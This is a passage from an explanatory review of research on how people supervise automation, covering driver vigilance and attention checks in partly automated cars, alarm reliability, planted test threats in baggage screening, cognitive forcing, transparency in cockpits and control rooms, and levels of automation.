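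In one experiment, 60 licensed drivers, taking part for course credit, spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself at 60 miles an hour along a straight road in fog. About one in 19 of the cars waiting at intersections stuck out 15 inches into the lane, a hazard the automation could not detect. Drivers had to press a button when they saw a car sticking out, and each waiting car was visible for only a third of a second. Cars appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four for others, either on alternate sides of the road or on a random side.

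Drivers caught fewer hazards after the first ten minutes, and the rate then stayed roughly level. They also raised fewer false alarms. By signal detection measures, they became less able to distinguish hazards from non-hazards and more reluctant to respond. They did worse when cars came faster or on an unpredictable side. They rated the work as demanding and were more distressed at the end than at the start.

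The researchers concluded that overload, not boredom, caused the decline, but their results only partly support this. Harder conditions lowered performance throughout the drive. Detections also fell more in the hardest condition (20%) than in the easiest (6%), as overload would predict, but the experiment was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

The task also differed greatly from supervising a machine that seldom fails. At the faster pace, each driver inspected 1,200 cars in 40 minutes, and 64 were hazards, about one every 38 seconds. The experimenters had taken away the drivers' phones. The experiment shows that people get worse at this kind of watching even when they can do little else. It cannot show what drivers do on an ordinary journey, when almost nothing goes wrong and a phone is within reach.

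In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined the results of 41 studies that compared manual with partly automated driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, when the automation was on.

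Some researchers found that automation reduced workload, others found no change, and Kim and colleagues found an increase, which they attributed to the strain of supervising the system for a long time. An average close to zero may therefore hide real effects in both directions. Questionnaires, physiological signals and reaction times also often indicate different levels of workload for the same drive. Findings on glances also vary. In one study, drivers looked at the touchscreen for slightly longer at a time but did not spend more time in total looking away from the road. In another, they kept their gaze on the road ahead as much as when driving by hand.

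An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), had suggested a large fall in workload. Drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the scale on average when driving by hand and 22.7% in highly automated driving. The two reviews do not necessarily conflict. Vasta and Biondi included measures other than drivers' own ratings. They also left out studies that tested only cars that do not need constant watching, which were the cars de Winter and colleagues were interested in. A driver who must watch all the time may well save less effort.

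More glances away from the road do not prove complacency, for the reason Moray and Inagaki gave. But even a very reliable driving system does not justify looking away for long, because a hazard it misses may leave the driver only a few seconds to react. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 176 feet during a two-second glance at a phone. Carmakers use attention checks to shorten the time drivers spend looking away.

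De Winter and colleagues found that automation can also make drivers more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers are, if they are motivated or instructed to look for objects around them. Drivers who did something else were less aware than manual drivers. The car frees some of the driver's attention in both cases, but drivers can follow an experimenter's instruction much more easily during a test drive than on their way to work every morning.

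## Can alarms, attention checks and forced judgement keep people engaged?

Mackworth's subjects kept watch better when the experimenter stayed in the room. Supervising every driver and control room operator in person is impractical, so designers have tried to make the equipment keep people engaged. They use alarms that alert a person when something goes wrong, sensors that check whether a driver is paying attention, fake threats inserted into X-rays of real baggage, and software that withholds its answer until the user has given one.

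### Alarms

An alarm relieves people of constant watching, but if it looks for something rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose that a condition is present in 1 case in 1,000, and that an alarm detects 99% of real cases and sounds by mistake in 1% of the others. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
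| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if the condition has probability p, and the alarm sounds in a share d of real cases and a share f of the others, the chance that an alarm is right is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is small, lowering f helps far more than raising d. Perfect detection would raise the 9% only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Making the plant safer makes each alarm less likely to be right. If engineers reduce the condition to 1 case in 100,000, the same alarm is right only about once in 1,000 times.

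An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be very useful. Someone who checks every alarm finds a real case about once in 11 checks, which is worthwhile if missing a real case is worse than making 11 checks. This is why Wiener and Curry could rate ground proximity warnings so favourably despite their false alarms.

In 1995, the psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues gave people a main task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. This is a poor strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a quarter of them at random misses three-quarters of the real events, and three-quarters of the alarms they do answer are false.

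False alarms also affect what people do when the alarm is silent. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking its silence to mean that all is well. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that missed events damaged only reliance, as one would expect, but false alarms damaged both. A designer who makes an alarm more sensitive, and so accepts more false alarms, may therefore lose reliance as well as compliance.

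False alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied the alerts that warn American air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting courses. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on a radar screen and judge an alert at a glance, which probably helps. People may be more inclined to ignore alarms when each check takes them away from other work for several minutes.

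### Steering-wheel sensors and the Autopilot recall

Alarms monitor the machine, but carmakers also need to know whether the driver is paying attention. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019) surveyed partly automated cars on sale around 2017 and found that most makers inferred attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. A typical steering sensor measures turning force, so it can detect that something is moving the wheel but not whether anyone is looking at the road.

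Drivers learn what such a sensor requires. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, first showed a flashing light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, it added beeps, and finally slowed the car and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

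First-stage reminders rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while reminders that escalated beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it started beeping. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the same period. After a reminder ended, drivers let go of the wheel about a second sooner.

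The sensor also measured compliance poorly. In 52% of first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough to register. Drivers ended some reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee. The time they spent looking at the road hardly changed, because glances away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points while glances at the display fell by 8. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study is good evidence that people learn the timing of reminders, but it had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show whether the reminders made drivers more or less attentive.

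Crash records show more directly that a driver can satisfy the sensor and still miss a hazard. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such crashes, including some into road maintenance vehicles. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car registered hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Where video existed, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Four of the 11 drivers received no reminder during their last stretch on Autopilot.

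NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla struck something in its path in 211 of these crashes, killing 14 people. In 109 crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. Of 135 drivers whose reactions they could reconstruct, 82% did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among carmakers because it combined weak checks on drivers with automation they could use very widely.

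Steering by hand also switched off Autopilot's steering, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. This may affect attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that drivers are more inclined to take an active role when the system lets them steer.

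These crashes, like Strauch's accidents, cannot show how often supervision fails. NHTSA also acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla learned mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, for a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. NHTSA then closed its investigation, concluding that there had been a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy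 and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers are watching the road. In September 2026, a member of Congress asked the government to act on videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News had found 43 such videos, 17 of them from that year. The videos suggest that some drivers still get past the checks, but they don't show how many. NHTSA was also still investigating individual crashes. In June it began looking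 into one in Katy, Texas, where a Model 3 reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

### Cameras

A camera can track where a driver's head or eyes are pointing, which is a closer measure of attention than force on the wheel. To earn a good rating from IIHS, a car must monitor both gaze and hands, give an inattentive driver visual and audible warnings, and stop itself if the driver does not respond. It must also meet requirements that have little to do with attention, such as keeping automatic emergency braking on. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*, which uses a test protocol from March 2024, rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. Tesla's Autopilot was rated poor, though IIHS had tested a version from before the recall.

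The two Ford systems scored highest for driver monitoring, with a rating of acceptable, but were rated poor overall. One of them, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads and uses a camera to track their gaze. It was in use during two fatal crashes in early 2024 that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

In San Antonio, a Ford on BlueCruise hit a stationary car at almost 75 miles an hour and killed its driver. The system gave its first alert only after a driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and even a brief glance forward reset the clock. It alerted the Ford's driver 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, and both times he looked up for long enough to end the alert. In the last five seconds, as the car covered about 550 feet, he looked mostly at the central screen, which showed navigation directions.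 The NTSB found that he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and going 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone, so better monitoring of her gaze might not have prevented the crash.

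The NTSB wants Ford to add up short glances over a longer period and to recognise when drivers are looking at an object between them and the road. Both changes would close known gaps and make it harder for a driver to satisfy the system without watching the road. But a camera still measures only where someone is looking. IIHS rates the design of the safeguards, not the cars' crash records, so its ratings do not show how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

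Better reminders may also do little about distraction in general. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 29 people driving a Volvo with partial automation, some before and some after the maker updated the attention reminders. Every group spent more time eating, grooming or using devices with the automation on than with it off. Drivers with the updated reminders were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the automation. But they were recruited differently from the other groups, so the study cannot isolate the update's effect.

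### Planted threats

Baggage screening has the same problem as a rare-event alarm, but a person does the detecting. Very few passengers carry a bomb, and people often miss things they rarely see. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

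Some of these misses may happen because people who press "no" hundreds of times in a row can press it again by mistake. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe and his colleagues still found more misses with rare targets when people searched X-rays of bags and could correct themselves, and later found the same in newly trained airport screeners.

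Experienced professionals are affected too. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. This problem differs from the vigilance decrement because the rarity of cancer can make radiologists miss more cases even when their performance doesn't decline during a session.

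Airports try to counter this with threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener that it was a test and whether they caught it. This makes threats appear more often and lets managers measure how many of them screeners catch. Because the software has a record of the threats it planted, it also gives screeners the feedback that eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments.

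Laboratory work gives some support for this. Wolfe and his colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. They also found that rarity mainly made people more reluctant to report a target, without making them much worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Planted threats should therefore produce more false alarms as well as more hits, leading to more searches of innocent passengers' bags. People in the 2005 experiment still missed 16% of targets when targets appeared one time in ten, and matching even that frequency would mean planting a threat in about every tenth bag. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stored images, in which case their scores would overstate how well they find real weapons.

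Planting errors works only if someone can remove them before they do harm. A false diagnosis can safely test a reviewer if a colleague withdraws it immediately after the check, but no carmaker can safely plant a steering fault in a car travelling at 70 miles an hour. The 2019 survey of ways to keep drivers engaged discusses a milder version, the designer Donald Norman's suggestion that a car could seem less capable than it is so that its driver pays more attention. Drivers who discovered this might reasonably stop trusting the information the car gives them.

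Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that any company relying on people to check AI should mix known errors into the work, measure how many its reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. This is a sensible minimum, but measuring one reviewer well takes many planted errors. Someone who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

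### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing instead tries to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In the strictest version, they have to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This addresses the problem Endsley described, that people start from an AI's recommendation and then look for evidence about it. Someone who already has an answer can at least notice when the machine's differs.

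In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms of forcing with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants answered first and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away, and another group had no AI.

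People in the forcing conditions followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this overreliance. Forcing was more helpful for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so it may do least for those most inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests. The task had low stakes and required no expertise. In ordinary work, answering independently every time also uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

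Neely reports on a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians remarked, without being prompted, that the AI had become less reliable. Asking them directly raised the share who noticed from 12.5% to 37.5%.

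In the final stage the AI was always wrong, but the physicians were right more than half the time, so they were not simply copying it. Although each correct answer contradicted the AI, most of them did not conclude from these disagreements that the system had broken down, or at least did not say so. It is harder to tell how much the AI misled them, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual cues in that stage, which could have lowered accuracy whatever the AI suggested.

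One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the final stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is puzzling because committing to an answer should have offered some protection from an AI that was always wrong. With so few physicians, chance may explain part of the gap. The participants were also doing a single laboratory task, 38% of them were still in training, and the AI deteriorated much more abruptly than most systems do. The result does not refute Buçinca and her colleagues, who measured how often people followed wrong suggestions on a much easier task. But forcing people to answer first can only work if their own answers are reasonably good, and people often use an AI because they cannot answer well without one.

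The study suggests that organisations should look for malfunctions across thousands of decisions. A single doctor would struggle to detect them even with perfect feedback. Over ten cases, an AI that is 90% reliable makes one error on average and one that is 60% reliable makes four, but the worse system will still make three or fewer about 38% of the time. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would see about 400 errors from the worse system and 100 from the better one, provided that someone had established the right answers.

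## Does it help to show people what the machine is doing?

Someone can watch a machine closely and still not know what it is doing. Transparent design is supposed to prevent this by showing what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Norman (1989) made an influential early case for transparency in *The "Problem" of Automation*. He argued that machines giving people too little feedback caused the accidents that critics blamed on too much automation.

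### The silent autopilot

Norman imagined two captains, one who hands control to the autopilot and one who hands it to the first officer to fly manually. An engine then slowly loses power, or fuel leaks from one wing. The autopilot silently corrects for the growing imbalance, so the first captain notices only by chance, or when the autopilot reaches its limit, as on the Boeing 747 that dived over the Pacific. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Neither captain is flying the aircraft, so Norman concluded that the first was out of the loop because of the lack of feedback.

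The fuel leak happened on a real flight, in a three-engined jet at 35,000 feet. The second officer noticed fuel dropping in a tank that should not have been feeding any engine. While he went to look at the wing, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been holding it there to keep the wings level, because the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. None of the crew had noticed the wheel turn, although it was visible to all of them. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel, even though he had read the incident report.

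Norman's other main example involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer had remarked that they were too low, and the captain had not answered. The captain was incapacitated, but he was also the airline's president and hardly ever answered, so his silence did not seem unusual. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the flights ended in simulated crashes.

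These cases support Norman's claim that people can lose track of a situation without any automation, but they weaken his comparison with a first officer. Human colleagues do not always speak up, and when they do, others do not always act. His example of the two captains was a thought experiment that he was still planning to test properly.

Norman also admitted that nobody knew how to build the feedback he wanted. A competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was turning the wheel unusually far, but the next fault would involve a different system, and a machine that commented on everything would be irritating. He thought designers neglected feedback partly because automation works without it. He wanted them to make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, because at the time it could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people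 properly informed.

### Knowing which mode the machine is in

Feedback matters particularly when a machine has several modes, because the same action can have different effects in each. Mode awareness is knowing which mode a machine is in and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested mode awareness in 20 airline pilots. Each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it.

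Most pilots managed routine jobs such as changing the route but had more trouble with rare events. Sarter and Woods asked them how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Of the four who included it, one did not know why it was necessary. Only five pilots could name both main mode indications that would appear during the take-off run.

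Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the guidance symbols disappeared from the display. Although the pilots were looking straight at the display, some took several minutes to notice, so a missing symbol is evidently a poor warning.

Some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods thought that weak feedback helps keep such gaps hidden, because pilots who cannot see what the automation is doing cannot learn from experience how it works. Pilots can also get by for years with the few methods they know well. The experimenters chose events that would expose misunderstandings, so their figures measure how pilots cope with those events, not how often mode confusion occurs on ordinary flights.

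Automation can also change mode without a direct command, for example to keep the aircraft within a safe speed range, and the pilot then has to notice a change they did not ask for. On Asiana Airlines flight 214, the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, a pilot's own action changed the mode without his realising it. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying was trying to descend faster.

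| What the pilot flying did | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Selected a mode called "flight level change speed" | A faster descent | The aircraft started to climb, because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | The autothrottle would still maintain the selected speed | The autothrottle switched to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. |
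| Left the levers at idle | The autothrottle would add thrust when necessary | The aircraft kept slowing down. |

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes a flight in which a display in front of each pilot showed the word HOLD in green, but neither the two pilots nor the observer sitting behind them noticed. The pilot flying believed the autothrottle was "always working". The investigators found it "not surprising" that the crew missed the new mode indication, since research had shown that pilots often overlook such indications, especially unexpected ones.

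The airspeed was also on display. At 500 feet it was exactly on target at 137 knots, but it was falling and the engines were close to idle. A quick look at the speed would have reassured the crew just when they should have abandoned the landing. Cox, one of the investigators, notes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that 28 seconds passed after the speed dropped below its target before a pilot pushed the thrust levers forward. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

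The observer also called out the rate of descent three times. Later the other pilot said "It's low", which could have referred to the speed or the height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean the height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. He had not announced his mode changes, so his colleagues had less chance to correct him. Norman was right that comments can keep a crew informed, but they have to identify the problem, and "Nothing is controlling our speed" would have been far more useful than "It's low".

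A clearer label might have helped, since HOLD can easily suggest that the autothrottle is holding the speed. But many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could become dormant in this way. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and Asiana's training slides left it out. One instructor had encountered the problem himself and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying. According to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. Some pilots routinely switched both off and on again during certain approaches, but Boeing's manuals did not mention the practice.

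The investigators also blamed fatigue, inadequate training and poor supervision, so a better display might not have prevented the crash. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, involved a more basic failure, because Boeing had not told the pilots that the plane had software that could lower its nose. Boeing told airlines about the software the following month, before the second crash in March 2019. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the two accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency.

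### Displaying the physics of the process

Norman's main difficulty was that designers cannot write a comment for every possible fault. Ecological interface design partly avoids this by displaying the physical relationships that must hold in a process, whatever goes wrong. If 100 kilograms of water flow into a tank every second and 90 flow out, the tank should gain 10 kilograms a second. If it gains less, a display that shows all three quantities together lets an operator see that water is going missing, even if nobody foresaw that particular leak. On Norman's leaking jet, such a display could have compared the fuel the engines burned with the fuel the tanks lost.

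In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with six licensed crews from a nuclear power station, in a detailed simulator of their own type of plant. The crews used three sets of displays for the plant's turbine side: computer versions of the original control panels, an improved version with some extra graphics and trend lines, and ecological displays. All three had the same alarms.

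Each crew worked through six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes until an alarm sounded, then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the fault. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had listed in advance as the best response.

The ecological displays had a clear advantage only when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm and the fault was one the procedures did not cover. A display of physical relationships should be most useful then, because no alarm has sounded and no checklist applies. However, the theory also predicted that the displays would help operators solve unfamiliar problems after the alarm, and they made little difference there.

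The result is encouraging but rests on very few observations. Each crew used each type of display in only one scenario with an unfamiliar fault, so the main comparison is between six runs per display. The expert scored the operators while watching them work, and could presumably see which displays they were using. However, the participants were professionals with only about seven hours of training on the new displays, and more practice might have increased the benefit. Lau and colleagues also cite an earlier test with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator, which supported many of the favourable findings from laboratory studies.

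### Displaying the automation

Ecological displays mainly show the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that show what the automation is doing to the plant. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automation that operates individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and crews performed better with these displays. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and crews did not perform better with separate displays that showed what it was doing.

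Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency can compensate for hidden automation at the level of components, but that designers should be cautious about expecting the same benefit with automation that acts more like an agent. The warning is reasonable, but the experiments do not show why the benefit disappeared. One possible reason is that a controller does one thing and an operator can take in its state at a glance, while following a procedure means keeping track of a sequence of steps and the reasons for them. But the third experiment also used dedicated displays, which operators may have had to consult separately, so how the information was presented could be partly responsible.

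Transparency may be worth having even when it does not help the operator at the time. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that after a failure, plant owners and regulators also need to trace what the automation did.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a more hopeful result for automation that makes decisions, from air traffic control experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore. In these experiments, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a program that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The program worked perfectly for several sessions and then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic only from above, but half the participants also had a display showing the aircraft from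 the side, with their altitudes.

When the program first failed, people without the side view did much worse, while performance fell far less among those who had it. They could also answer more questions about where the aircraft were. The display gave controllers the information they needed to check the program's recommendation but did not explain its reasoning, although Wickens presents the result as a benefit of transparency. The display also slightly improved performance when the program was right, so some of the benefit may have come just from seeing altitudes.

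### When explanations make people more trusting

Explanations of AI advice often describe how the AI reached its answer without giving people an independent way to check the answer. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and his colleagues asked people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

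The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model, and showed some of them how the model calculated its predictions. Those who saw the calculations did not follow the model more closely overall, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. So an explanation can do harm by making an answer more persuasive, as in Bansal's experiment, or by distracting people from signs that it is wrong.

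Explanations can also reduce reliance on wrong answers. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because checking whether a suggested path runs into a wall takes less effort than finding a path from scratch. By contrast, when an AI classifies a review as positive, an explanation can highlight the words that influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the whole review.

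This suggests that designers should ask whether an explanation makes wrong answers easier to detect. People's ratings of how well they understand the AI do not measure this, because an explanation can be clear and convincing even when the answer is wrong. To find out, experimenters have to include wrong answers and count how many people accept them. Some AI systems now do much of their reasoning without showing it, which leaves people with less to check.

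### Asking the people who do the watching

Other researchers have started with what overseers want from an interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests, then used paper to design an interface for the task. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each.

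Many participants tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They wanted to know exactly what their job was and how the AI reached its decisions. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully and to discuss cases with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job design to produce twelve recommendations for oversight interfaces. They argue that overseers need to be motivated as well as informed, since even someone who fully understands a system may not bother to check it.

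The workshops show what people wanted after a short trial, but not whether the resulting designs would help anyone catch more errors. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, several of the same researchers then followed eight tutors through a three-month university statistics course. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote comments on how the assistant should behave.

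The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. In the ninth week, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

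Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to choose conversations, and sharing them created a sense of community. Most also felt more competent at the task. These are the opinions of a small group, and the researchers did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Norman described the same problem in 1989, writing that people without feedback may not know whether a machine has received their requests.

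The tutors had good reason to be unsure. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their comments before letting them affect students, so the comments changed the assistant only once during the course. A better display could not have shown the tutors the effect of their other comments, because there was none.

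## How much of the task should people keep?

Designers have to decide what to show people and which parts of a task to leave to them. Since the 1970s, researchers have drawn up scales of automation to describe the choices. Many have recommended a middle level, where the machine does much of the work but a person does enough to stay involved.

### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known scale for their 1978 review of undersea robots:

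| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
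| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides they should know. |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all. |

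The payment program that waits for a clerk's approval is at level 5, and the one that pays unless the clerk objects is at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, since the computer does the same amount of work at each. The scale therefore combines control and information, which a designer could set separately. It also covers little besides choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that filters out half the readings before an operator sees them can strongly influence the decision, but if the operator then decides alone, the system still ranks near the bottom of the scale.

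In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a fuller framework for deciding what to automate and how far. They applied levels of automation separately to the four stages of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For a hospital patient with an infection, for example, a monitor at the first stage measures temperature, heart rate and blood pressure and alerts a nurse to abnormal readings. At the second, a program combines the readings and classifies the patient as probably developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At the third, it recommends an antibiotic and a dose, and at the fourth, a pump delivers the drug.

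The hospital can choose a different level of automation for each stage. For the treatment decision, the program could list several antibiotics, recommend one, or order one unless a doctor objects. Because the stages are partly independent, a program could make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, or select the treatment after a doctor makes the diagnosis.

### The case for a middle course

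Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether people cope better with a system's failure if they still made part of the decision themselves before it failed. Most participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a conclusion, and the rest decided without help. Depending on the participant's group, the system recommended an option, acted once the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or decided and acted alone. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide for themselves.

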